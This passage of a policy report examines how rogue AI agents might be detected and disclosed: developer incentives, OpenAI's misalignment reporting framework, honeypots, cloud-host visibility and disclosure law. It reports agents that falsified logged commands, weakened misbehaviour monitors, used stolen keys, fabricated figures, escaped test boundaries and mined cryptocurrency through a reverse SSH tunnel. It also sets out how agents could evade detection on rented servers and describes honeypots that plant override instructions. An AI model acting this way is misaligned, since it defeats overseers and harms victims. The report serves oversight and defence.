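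Reading the records is harder than keeping them. METR's team received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. The team had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, but it means that even a complete set of logs may not be fully accurate.

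Agents can also interfere with the systems meant to detect them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents inside OpenAI's network could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, Ghaffary (2026) describes a later disclosure that OpenAI's coding agents had weakened an internal system meant to flag misbehaviour.

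Developers sometimes have outside partners run their tests. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which two such partners, rather than its own staff, noticed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries and reached the public internet. These partners have a commercial relationship with the company they would be reporting on.

A developer can see what customers send to the models it hosts, as well as what happens in its own tests. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known example, a campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and spent about ten days investigating. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. It estimated that Claude had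 done 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

Humans directed these agents, but the case shows what only a developer can observe. Each target could see only the attack on itself, while Anthropic could see the accounts behind all of them. A self-sustaining agent that relied on a hosted model would also send its requests through an account, but the developer would have to pick that account out from millions of others. The GTG-1002 operators made this harder by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be security testers.

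None of this works for an open-weight model running on someone else's machine, because the requests never reach the model's developer. For example, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers for its investigation, and saw it as an advantage that no data about the attack left them. An agent on a rented server would have the same privacy. The model's developer could learn of it only from another observer, and might then be unable to say who had started it.

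### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to speak

A developer that finds its own agent in somebody else's system takes a legal risk by disclosing it. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. That information could help other developers prevent another incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use it to show that the company had ignored a warning.

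About two days before OpenAI published its technical report, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face break-in, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. CyberScoop reports that 15 attorneys general had written to ask for more details. OpenAI's report still included the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, which a lawyer might have wanted to leave out. OpenAI may have expected the decision to come out anyway, because investigators can demand internal documents.

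A share offering gives a company reasons both to hide incidents and to disclose them. Bad news can lower the price investors will pay, but US securities law makes a company liable for leaving important facts out of its offering papers. That should lead companies to disclose large incidents more reliably than small ones, which they can argue would not matter to an investor. Anthropic filed papers for a US public offering in October, and several of its disclosures came out that month. There is no public evidence that the offering delayed any of its disclosures.

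It is harder to tell whether a developer is delaying to protect its reputation or because its investigation is unfinished, since an early account may be both embarrassing and wrong. OpenAI published its first statement on Hugging Face one day after identifying its agents, then took five weeks to produce the full report. That seems reasonable, since the victim got the essential fact at once. Delaying notice to a victim while the developer works out why its model misbehaved is harder to defend, because the victim needs to change its passwords whatever the cause.

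Outside investigators can face this pressure too. METR says in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in. It says this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR reports that, except where it says otherwise, this removed nothing important to its conclusions.

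Keeping an incident secret is risky, however, when someone else holds part of the evidence. In the following cases, disclosure came after the incident had been exposed or was likely to be. Hugging Face had an OpenAI server's name in its files, and the wiki posts were on public pages. Meta confirmed its incident after The Information had reported it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties had made them public.

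In the Indian cases, the developers told CERT-In even though no victim had noticed anything. They may have thought it was right, or wanted regulators and safety researchers to trust them. By October they also had reason to expect that someone would eventually find out. Outsiders cannot tell these motives apart, or know how many similar cases developers kept to themselves. Still, the Indian disclosures show that developers sometimes report break-ins for reasons other than fear that a victim is already suspicious.

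### OpenAI's framework for disclosure

On 16 September, OpenAI published the rules it had promised after the DseWiki episode, as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it had several cases to publish together.

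Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out the three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
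| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex; may involve notifying third parties or a wider safety review | None |

A published report should explain what happened, any harm it caused and how OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI intends to publish even when it cannot yet explain the behaviour, which removes a common reason for delay.

The last row is the obvious weakness. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the large-investigation track. So the cases most likely to involve a victim have no deadline. OpenAI could fix this without rushing its investigations by setting one deadline for telling victims and another for the full public report.

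The criteria for publication are also loose. OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, and its staff judge which cases deserve a report. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company was also working on ways to report incidents to the US government some weeks before the White House demanded immediate disclosure from every developer.

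The first six reports give an idea of what OpenAI was willing to publish. In one, a model looking for earnings figures searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it could not find the figures, it made them up. In another, agents that were supposed to use only local files shared them through a public file-hosting site. In a test in October 2025, a model that could not find a source uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file. That case became public about eleven months later, whereas OpenAI now aims to publish within six or twelve business days.

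OpenAI cautioned that the six were not a complete list, did not show how often misalignment happens, and did not cover the full range of severity. They are useful as examples of behaviour to look for. The notices OpenAI began sending to victims that month would have been a better guide to how many outside organisations its agents had affected.

### Would strict liability bring more reports?

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on liability for rogue AI agents on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, planned a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies.

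Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought that existing consumer protection and tort law could support civil cases. He thought criminal law would be harder to apply, because hacking offences may require proof of intent and legislators wrote them with human offenders in mind. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its agent causes even if the developer took every reasonable precaution.

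Most of the argument for strict liability concerns prevention and compensation. Its effect on reporting is less clear, and a simple calculation helps. Suppose that an incident costs a developer L in damages if it reports it. If it stays silent, there is a probability p that the story comes out anyway, and it then pays L plus an extra cost C for having hidden the incident. C might include fines, lost trust and a less forgiving jury. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

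L < p × (L + C), which is the same as C > L × (1 − p) / p.

As an invented example, suppose a developer would owe the victim $10 million in damages if it reported a break-in. If the victim has good logs and there is an 80% chance that the truth comes out anyway, reporting is cheaper on average when being caught concealing the break-in would add more than $2.5 million to the damages. If the victim has noticed nothing and the chance is only 20%, it would have to add more than $40 million. Companies care about things other than money, but the difference shows why it is harder to get them to report break-ins that victims haven't noticed.

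Strict liability increases L when a careful developer would otherwise have owed little or nothing. If p and C stay the same, silence becomes more attractive in those cases. Strict liability could also discourage developers from searching old transcripts, since anything they find might make them liable. The Indian organisations learned of the intrusions because developers had done such searches.

The drawback of a recklessness rule is that the most valuable parts of an incident report, what the company knew and how it responded, are also the most dangerous to publish, because they decide the case. OpenAI's admission that its staff saw the message board on 27 June and let the test run would be central evidence of recklessness. It would matter much less under strict liability, because the company would owe damages whether or not it had been reckless. Strict liability on its own would therefore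 probably lead developers to report fewer incidents that nobody else had noticed, but to be franker about the ones they did report.

Congress could shift the balance by changing the other terms. A heavy penalty for hiding an incident from its victim would raise C, and reducing damages for developers that report quickly would lower their L. If potential victims kept logs for longer, p would rise, because they could still discover an intrusion months later. CERT-In now asks Indian organisations to keep security logs for at least 180 days, which would have covered the two months Anthropic took to find the Philadelphia tip and the four months Google took to confirm its break-ins.

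## Honeypots and attack logs: what threat intelligence firms catch

Few of the organisations that developers' agents entered in 2026 were looking for agents, but threat intelligence firms, which collect information about attackers and sell or publish it, constantly look for intruders. Some run honeypots, decoy systems that nobody has an honest reason to use, so almost everything a honeypot records comes from someone scanning or attacking. The firms also search for servers that attackers have carelessly left open. In the autumn of 2026, both methods produced detailed records of AI agents at work, and people turned out to be directing the agents.

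### Symantec's decoy AI service

The security company Symantec set up an online decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. Attackers want such services because they can run a model at the owner's expense. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the decoy recorded over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses before Symantec published its findings on 21 October.

Most of the requests came from attackers searching for open models or testing stolen access keys, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). But in the summer somebody mistook the decoy for a working model and sent it the full instructions for an attack agent. The agent was to find vulnerable systems, steal from them and install cryptocurrency-mining software, running for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. The request described about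 74 tools for doing this.

An agent that uses somebody else's model must send it the prompt, so a decoy model can capture instructions that victims never see. However, this decoy did not run the tools, so it recorded only a plan, and Symantec could not see whether the agent worked. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, notes that Symantec's report does not give the number of attackers or victims. Counting addresses would not help much, because one operator can use many addresses and several operators can share a tool. A day after the instructions arrived, a different address sent the decoy a script for installing mining software. The same operator may have sent both, but it is impossible to tell from the addresses.

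The agent was human-directed because its operators had chosen its aims and told it not to ask permission, a setting they called "Skynet" mode. It would run on other people's models and keep reinfecting machines, which Symantec described as "a design meant to sustain itself". It might therefore have kept running for some time after its operators lost interest, still following their orders.

### The server that Amazon found open

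Amazon's threat intelligence team found a server running Cairn, an open-source framework whose agents look for ways to break into computer systems. The server had no password and held the operator's prompts, the project settings and the agents' output, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026).

The operation began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes*. The operator gave the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and a goal, which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, quotes as "obtain shell access" (the ability to run commands on a machine). The agents chose the steps themselves. They spent about 16 hours on one university's database and more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords elsewhere, and failed both times.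 They then found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a medical imaging program. They went from examining the program to writing files on the university's server in about 11 minutes, and gained full control of the server in a later session.

The operator intervened in one session, giving the agents a connection into a second university's network and telling them to attack other machines there. Amazon infers that the attacker had used the same flaw to get into that network. It also linked the operation, with moderate confidence, to a China-based or China-aligned group, because the prompts were in simplified Chinese, the timestamps were in China's time zone and the targets fitted such a group. This evidence doesn't show how many people used the server, or whether they had other servers or victims.

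Other firms' findings suggest that a single server can miss much of the activity. Help Net Security reports that Amazon was the fourth firm in about two months to document Cairn in real attacks. One of the others, NorForge, found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels and tied them to three groups, the largest of which had run over 1,100 attack projects. UA.News' *Amazon says AI agents found a zero-day vulnerability in 11 minutes* cites Palo Alto Networks' count of 25 autonomous operations against at least 19 organisations. The firms may have counted some of the same operations.

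The stored prompts and the operator's return clearly show that a human directed this agent. The universities had neither piece of evidence, so the 16 hours of failed attempts would have looked the same to them whether the operator was asleep or there was no operator.

### Recognising an agent without its prompt

Symantec and Amazon knew they were dealing with AI because they could read the prompts. Firms usually have much less evidence. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) warns that AI use is often invisible in the data that security products collect. In May 2026 Sophos found about a dozen agents writing and testing malware inside a customer's network, but it could see what they were doing only because the attacker had left the framework on a device that Sophos could examine.

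In an earlier experiment, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the AI safety group Palisade Research tried to identify agents from their behaviour alone. It set up servers that looked easy to break into and planted text in them for language models to read. The text included commands to ignore previous instructions and do something else, and requests to reveal those instructions. An ordinary attack script carries on because it can't interpret the text, while a person who reads it has little reason to obey and takes longer to respond. Palisade therefore looked for visitors that both followed the planted instructions and responded faster than a person could.

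According to a 2025 post by the security company Dropzone AI, Palisade had singled out nine interactions from 12.4 million attempts, or about one in 1.4 million. By June 2026 the total number of attempts had passed 16.6 million.

One in 1.4 million is the share of attempts made by agents. The share of attackers who used an agent could be higher, because a single script can make thousands of attempts while an agent may visit once. The test also misses agents that ignore planted instructions, as developers train their models to do. On the other hand, some of the nine may have been researchers trying out their own agents. Dropzone AI plausibly explains the low number by saying that scripts were cheap and reliable, so attackers had little to gain from switching.

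Later honeypots have built on the idea. One researcher hid similar instructions in a decoy website and, within hours, recorded a 19-minute burst of 58 requests that looked like an agent's, according to a summary on daily.dev. The security firm Zenity set up decoy AI services that drew nearly 10,000 attack attempts, though it concedes in *Proof Over Prediction* that such coverage is still limited. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that knowledge of how attacking agents behave is "almost entirely lacking". They want existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents, and governments and philanthropists to create a market for honeypots designed to attract agents.

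Such honeypots would catch agents that search widely for targets, but would probably miss one that goes straight for a particular organisation, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face. Decoy models should work better against a self-sustaining agent that has lost access to its developer's model and needs another, though the agent would have many real models to choose from. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) cites a survey that found 175,000 publicly accessible servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. If 100 of those were decoys, an agent that tried 1,000 of the servers at random would have roughly a 44% chance of reaching at least one decoy.

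### An absent operator or none at all

A firm that knows it has caught an agent still has to find out whether anyone sent it. A campaign Amazon reported in November shows how similar an agent someone sent and one acting on its own can look. From 3 October to 5 November, decoys in MadPot, Amazon's honeypot network, received requests from agents running on ARTEX, another open-source attack framework. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, reports that the requests included the agents' operating memory, the notes they carried from one step to the next.

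The agents stole keys to commercial AI models and used them to get the computing they needed to steal more. Amazon called this a "self-sustaining operation", as quoted in Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. A rogue agent might well sustain itself the same way. But humans directed these agents. The memory showed that operators had told them which countries to work through and in what order, and had put mainland China off limits.

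Even when a log contains an instruction, a person may not have written it. In ARTEX, a planning agent breaks the operator's objective into tasks and assigns them to worker agents, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. A sensor that received only a worker's request might record an instruction that another agent wrote. Amazon also could not verify every result in the captured memory, so an agent's account of its work may be wrong.

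An analyst can look for several kinds of evidence, all of them fallible:

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that sets a criminal goal | A person sent the agent | Another agent may have written the prompt |
| New orders partway through | A person is supervising | An operator may never need to give any |
| Money or stolen data going to an outside account | A person is profiting | Agents can hold cryptocurrency wallets |
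| A task that looks like a developer's test question | The agent may have strayed from a test | Anyone can copy a published test |
| Days of activity without new orders | Very little | Absent operators and rogue agents both produce it |

Some invented figures show why the last row counts for so little. Suppose that one in 1,000 attacks by agents is the work of a rogue agent. Suppose also that all rogue agents, and 30% of human-directed ones, go two days without new orders. After watching an agent for two such days, an analyst should put the chance that it is rogue at

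0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.3) ≈ 0.3%.

That is about three times the starting figure and still tiny. Evidence would raise the chance much more if human-directed agents hardly ever produced it. If half of all rogue agents' logs contained a developer's test question, and only one in 10,000 human-directed agents' logs did, finding such a question would raise the chance that the agent was rogue to about 83%. The starting figure is a guess, but the true figure is surely low because so many people run these tools. Around the time the FBI issued a notice about ARTEX in November, the security firm Arete was tracking about 4,100 addresses that might host it.

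Much of what firms know about operators comes from the operators' mistakes. In an earlier case, AWS saw in full how one attacker used AI because the attacker had stored AI-written attack plans on a public server. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes an agent that accidentally published its own home directory, which gave Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, an unusually complete record. The files showed that a person was sending the agent commands through Telegram. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* reports that the same person was also carrying out attacks by hand. A rogue agent could make a similar mistake, and its files might then show that nobody was giving it orders.

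Without such luck, a firm needs the developer's help. Unit 42's case suggests that firms can get it, since OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused the attacker's requests and that it had disabled a linked account. A firm could similarly send a captured prompt to the large developers and ask whether it came from one of their tests. That would not help with an open-weight model on a private machine.

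### Why firms publish, and why they wait

Security firms publish their findings partly to win customers, because a striking discovery advertises both their sensors and their products. AWS began a series of posts about its threat intelligence by explaining that customers increasingly ask where it comes from. Capacity reports that MadPot, Amazon's honeypot system, handles about 750 million interactions a day, and that Amazon uses what it learns from them in security products it sells.

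The same incentive encourages dramatic names. The security firm Sysdig announced what it assessed to be "the first documented case of agentic ransomware", named the attacker JADEPUFFER and coined the term "agentic threat actor". Sysdig defines that term to include an operator who uses an AI agent to attack. Yet Biometric Update's *Agentic ransomware attacks show LLM ‘narrating its own intent the entire way’* says that nobody has to tell JADEPUFFER to attack. TechRadar's headline about Symantec's find called a criminal's tool a "rogue AI agent". If the press uses that phrase for every attack that runs without supervision, readers will find it harder to notice when a firm reports an agent that attacked without being sent by anyone.

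Firms also have reasons to delay publishing. A firm that finds an agent in a client's network usually owes the client confidentiality, and a firm that sells a threat feed may want subscribers to get the details first. Publishing can also cut off a useful source of information. Once Amazon described the open Cairn server, the server's operator had reason to close it, and an agent's operators would stop sending prompts to a decoy they knew about.

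Delaying publication sometimes protects other people. Amazon reported the MONAI Label flaw to the program's developers before publishing. The developers issued a warning on 18 November, Amazon published its account two days later, and a corrected version followed on 22 November, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026). In the meantime, firms can warn people privately, as Amazon did with customers whom the ARTEX agents might have affected. They can also share technical details with other defenders where the law protects such sharing.

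### Would they be the first to publish a rogue agent?

These firms have reason to report a rogue agent publicly sooner than anyone else would. They are looking for attackers, they needn't fear blame for someone else's agent, and they have no client to protect when the target is a decoy. A confirmed case would also bring them far more publicity than another criminal tool.

Their record in 2026 only weakly supports this. Amazon published its Cairn findings 73 days after the operation began. Symantec captured its agent's instructions in the summer and published in late October, so it took at least about a month. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in three days after the intrusion ended, and the researchers who found the German wiki in late August published on 4 September. Threat intelligence firms were not the first to disclose any of the rogue agent cases described so far.

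The comparison is a little unfair, because Symantec and Amazon had caught human-directed agents and were under less pressure to publish quickly. A firm that caught a rogue agent would worry that a rival, the victim or the developer might announce it first, and realistically so, since four firms documented Cairn within about two months. A firm that knew it had a rogue agent on its own decoy would therefore probably publish within days or weeks, but one that found the agent in a client's network might never be free to publish.

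But the firm would first need to know that the agent was rogue. Asking the developer could settle that, and would also let the developer announce the incident itself. A firm that didn't ask would most likely publish the find as an unusually autonomous criminal tool, much as Hugging Face at first blamed a human attacker. The public would then get the evidence early, but with the wrong description. Firms could make such mistakes easier to correct by publishing the prompts they capture, with stolen credentials and dangerous details removed, so developers could check them against their own tests.

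## A rented GPU server: what the cloud provider sees and may disclose

Threat intelligence firms mostly come across an agent when it attacks something, but the cloud provider that rents it a server has records even if it never attacks anyone.

Suppose an agent signs up with a hosting company under a made-up name, pays with a prepaid card and rents a server with eight GPUs, the graphics processors that run most AI models. It downloads an open-weight model and runs it there, so no AI developer receives its requests. Nobody told the agent to do this, but the hosting company has no way of knowing that.

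Eight GPUs is a realistic size for the server. If each has 80 gigabytes of memory, the server has 640 gigabytes in total. A model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes and leaves 240 for the data it handles while running. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a system with frontier capabilities needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, and 72 or more for some designs.

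Such a server is expensive for a single agent. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 per GPU per hour, eight GPUs cost $480 a day, over six times the $75 that Bollinger and colleagues estimate for a very active agent on a hosted model. The agent might still rent one to stay out of a developer's logs or to run several copies of itself. A $500 prepaid card would last about a day, so the agent would have to keep adding new cards to its account, which is a common sign of fraud.

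### What the provider sees

By default, the provider has roughly these records:

| Record | What the provider learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up data | A name, an email address, perhaps a phone number, and the internet address used | Whether the person exists |
| Billing | Card details, amounts, hours of use | Who obtained the card, and how |
| Network flows | Which addresses the server contacts, when, and how much data it sends | What the encrypted traffic contains |
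| Power and GPU load | That the processors are busy | What program is keeping them busy |
| Abuse complaints | That somebody says the server scanned or attacked them | Whether anyone ordered it |

A provider may know even the GPU load only roughly. It can measure the machine's power draw from outside, but exact figures often depend on monitoring software inside the server, which the agent has no reason to install.

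The provider does not normally see prompts, the model's answers, files or memory. On an ordinary virtual server, it controls the software that runs the virtual machine and could often copy the disk or memory, but large clouds restrict their staff from doing this, and customers would leave if it were routine. Some servers also offer confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the host doesn't hold. The provider can still see the bill and the traffic, and switch the machine off.

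None of the visible records looks strange by itself. A rental firm sells heavy GPU use, and a company running a customer-service chatbot day and night would produce much the same load as an agent hosting its own model. The cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed named jumps in GPU use and unauthorised new hardware as the most visible signs of such an agent, which is true inside an organisation that did not expect them.

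Automatic alarms may not help much. A security engineer who had worked on flagging odd behaviour by servers and browsers told the same researchers, "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better, but nobody yet has a confirmed case of a self-sustaining agent to base one on.

### Large clouds, rental firms and marketplaces

The invented customer might not get past sign-up at a large cloud such as Amazon's or Microsoft's. These companies usually give new accounts little or no access to powerful GPUs until they request it, and often refuse prepaid cards. They also have staff who deal with fraud and abuse. Specialist GPU rental firms offer similar hardware, often with fewer sign-up steps and smaller security teams.

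On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, a third party owns the machine and controls its network connection, while the marketplace takes the payment and holds the sign-up details. The owner can often read the files of a program running on the machine, so a hobbyist with a rack of GPUs can have a better view of the agent than a large cloud provider's employees would. But the owner may not know the customer's name, and has little reason to read the files while the customer keeps paying. To connect the files with the account, the owner would have to contact the marketplace, and the marketplace would have to believe the owner's description of them.

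### Calls to model providers

Bollinger and colleagues think the best place to detect an agent is in its requests to a hosted model. Few companies have the hardware to serve frontier models, so any agent that depends on such a model must contact one of them. The cloud provider hosting the agent's server can see those connections in its network records, but encryption hides the content of the requests. The company serving the model can usually read them.

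A cloud provider can see the connections much more easily than it can pick out the suspicious ones. Bollinger and colleagues concede that only unusual volume or timing would distinguish an agent from ordinary developers. In the DseWiki case, Microsoft carried nearly all the suspicious traffic, and there is no public sign that it noticed. A large cloud provider that also serves models could in principle spot suspicious connections more easily by comparing a customer's server records with the same customer's requests to a model.

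The invented customer avoids this detection point by running its model locally, on a rented server with eight data-centre GPUs, which meets the minimum the cybersecurity director gave. Some of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees thought local models a minor concern. One software engineer described those that run on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 as "really not that smart", and expected rising memory prices to push capable AI further towards the large clouds. That is a fair point about desktop computers, but it doesn't apply to the customer's rented server.

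The paper's account of fully local agents, which leave almost no outside trace, also assumes that the operator owns the hardware. If the operator rents it instead, the host becomes an outside observer and there is a bill. The host might see the server download a very large file from a site that distributes models, but many honest customers start the same way. After that, the server need not contact any model provider.

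An agent might also prefer a local model because it could choose one that had been modified to remove safety training. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of 8,608 collections of such open-weight models. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals. A hosted model's developer can also treat a series of refusals as a warning, but nobody is watching for refusals on a private server.

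### How a cloud firewall exposed ROME

Network traffic can reveal an agent even when the host sees none of its prompts. ROME, the Alibaba-linked agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, is the best documented example. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, confirms the main points of the press reports and explains how the researchers traced alerts to the agent.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. The researchers first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the odd traffic consistently matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the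 commands itself.

The hidden connection to an outside computer was a reverse SSH tunnel, which lets that computer reach back into the network. Firewalls often block incoming connections more strictly than outgoing ones, so such a tunnel can get around them.

The evidence comes only from the researchers. They give no dates, no amount of cryptocurrency and no logs that an outsider could check. They rule out the task prompts as the cause, but do not discuss whether a file the agent read could have contained planted instructions. That would matter under the US agencies' definition of a control incident. Still, two separate sets of records match, which is much stronger evidence that the agent was responsible than the firewall alerts alone.

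The firewall alerted the customer, a research team that wanted to know what had happened. In the invented case, the customer is the agent. It could leave an optional firewall off or ignore the warnings, so the provider's own staff would have to watch for the same signs. Some providers look for cryptomining, because miners often pay with stolen cards, but an agent that only runs a model would not trigger that check.

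The episode did not get immediate attention after the paper was published either. The researchers described it in a subsection on safety training data, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) appeared on 7 March, more than two months after the paper.

### What US law lets a provider disclose

In the United States, the main limit on what a provider that becomes suspicious can disclose is section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code, part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The section applies to companies that offer storage or computer processing to the public, which describes a cloud host well.

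The law treats the contents of communications differently from records about the customer. Contents are the information in a message or file, while records include the customer's name, payment details and connection times. According to the text on FindLaw, a provider may not knowingly disclose to anyone the contents it holds for a customer, unless an exception applies. This rule covers material that a computer creates by processing what the customer sent, so it probably covers much of what the agent writes on its server.

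A provider may give records to "any person other than a governmental entity", but it may not volunteer them to a government body without an exception. Under this section, the provider could tell a newspaper the name on the account but, without an exception, could not volunteer it to the FBI. The usual defence of this odd result is that the government, unlike a newspaper, has the power to get the records through legal process such as a subpoena. The government needs a warrant for contents stored for 180 days or less, according to vLex's *18 U.S.C. § 2703 Required Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records* (2023).

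Several exceptions could apply to the invented customer:

- **Consent.** The subscriber can agree to disclosure. If the agent opened the account by itself, there may be nobody to ask. A developer that recognised its own agent could try to claim the account and consent, but it would have to convince the provider.
- **The provider's own protection.** A provider may disclose what it needs to in order to protect its rights or property. That fits payment fraud or an attack on the provider's network. It is a poor fit for an agent that pays its bills and attacks somebody else.
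- **Emergencies.** A provider that believes in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious physical injury may tell the government without waiting for legal process. An agent interfering with a hospital's systems would probably qualify, and one mining cryptocurrency would not. The mere existence of a self-sustaining agent might alarm the provider's engineers, but its lawyers would want a more specific danger.
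- **Evidence found by accident.** A provider may give the police contents that it came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A technician who noticed a list of stolen passwords while repairing a disk could report it. One who had searched the disk for evidence could not rely on this exception.

The last exception covers contents but has no equivalent for records. The technician's employer could therefore disclose the stolen passwords under it, but would need another exception or legal process to disclose the customer's name.

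For the four recipients the provider is most likely to consider, the Act works out as follows:

| Recipient | Account records | Contents of the server |
|---|---|---|
| Police | With legal process or consent, for the provider's protection, or in an emergency | The same, plus evidence of a crime found by accident |
| Another host | Yes | With consent, or if the provider's own protection requires it |
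| The model's developer | Yes | With consent, or if the provider's own protection requires it |
| A journalist | Yes | In practice, only with consent |

The cloud provider can give the developer the customer's account records, but not contents such as prompts. The prompts might show whether the agent came from one of the developer's own tests, which the developer could not learn from a made-up name and a prepaid card number.

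It is unclear how the Act would apply if the customer turned out to be software. Congress wrote it to protect people and organisations, and a court might decide that an account with nobody behind it has no privacy to protect. Customers can sue over unlawful disclosures, so a provider would need to be sure of that before disclosing anything, and a cautious one would assume that a person was behind the account.

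The Act is less restrictive about reports that identify no customer, so a provider could probably tell the government that it had found an agent renting a server and describe how the agent behaved, without giving account details. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information can also override confidentiality rules for some technical data. But section 2702 only permits disclosure and does not require a provider to report a rogue agent.

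### Contracts and European law

A short forum post, *How do you shut down an escaped model?*, asks what would happen if someone called Amazon's cloud division to report a rogue AI running on one of its servers. The author doubts the staff would respond sensibly and wonders whether they would have the legal right to shut it down.

Cloud contracts normally let the provider suspend an account for false details, fraudulent payment or attacks on other systems, and often for merely posing a security risk. The invented customer's false name would usually be enough. Getting the provider's staff to act is harder than establishing their right to do so, because the caller must identify the right account and offer some evidence, and abuse teams receive many mistaken or malicious complaints.

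Contracts can also forbid disclosures that the Stored Communications Act allows. A provider that has promised to keep customers' details confidential could breach that promise by naming a customer to a journalist. But many providers reserve the right in their terms to report suspected crimes to the authorities. A provider might argue that a customer who accepted those terms had consented to disclosure, though a court might require more explicit consent.

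In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation protects information about identifiable people. The provider cannot be sure that the name on the invented account is fake, so it would have to treat it as a real person's. To pass the name on, it needs a legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. The regulation's preamble recognizes reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest. Warning another provider about fraud may also qualify, if the warning includes no more information than necessary. Giving the name to a journalist would be much harder to justify. The American rules for account records are nearly the opposite, because a provider can give the records to the press more easily than to the police.

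European law also imposes a narrow duty to report. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, hosting services, including cloud hosts, must promptly inform the authorities when they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening somebody's life or safety. Mining cryptocurrency, card fraud and most break-ins wouldn't qualify. The same law rules out any general obligation to monitor customers, and a host that doesn't monitor them is unlikely to learn anything it must report.

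Article 18 also refers to criminal offences, which normally need a human offender. A host that knew no human was behind a dangerous rogue agent could therefore argue that there was no offence to report, although relying on this would be unwise if lives were at risk. If the host mistook the agent for a human attacker, it would clearly have to report it.

### Whether cloud firms must identify their customers

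The United States has proposed requiring cloud firms to check who their customers are, as banks must, but had not adopted the rule by 2026, as far as public sources show. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2024, to executive orders from 2021 and 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as not yet final. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a more recent blog post from an identity-checking company, also describes the final rule as still to come.

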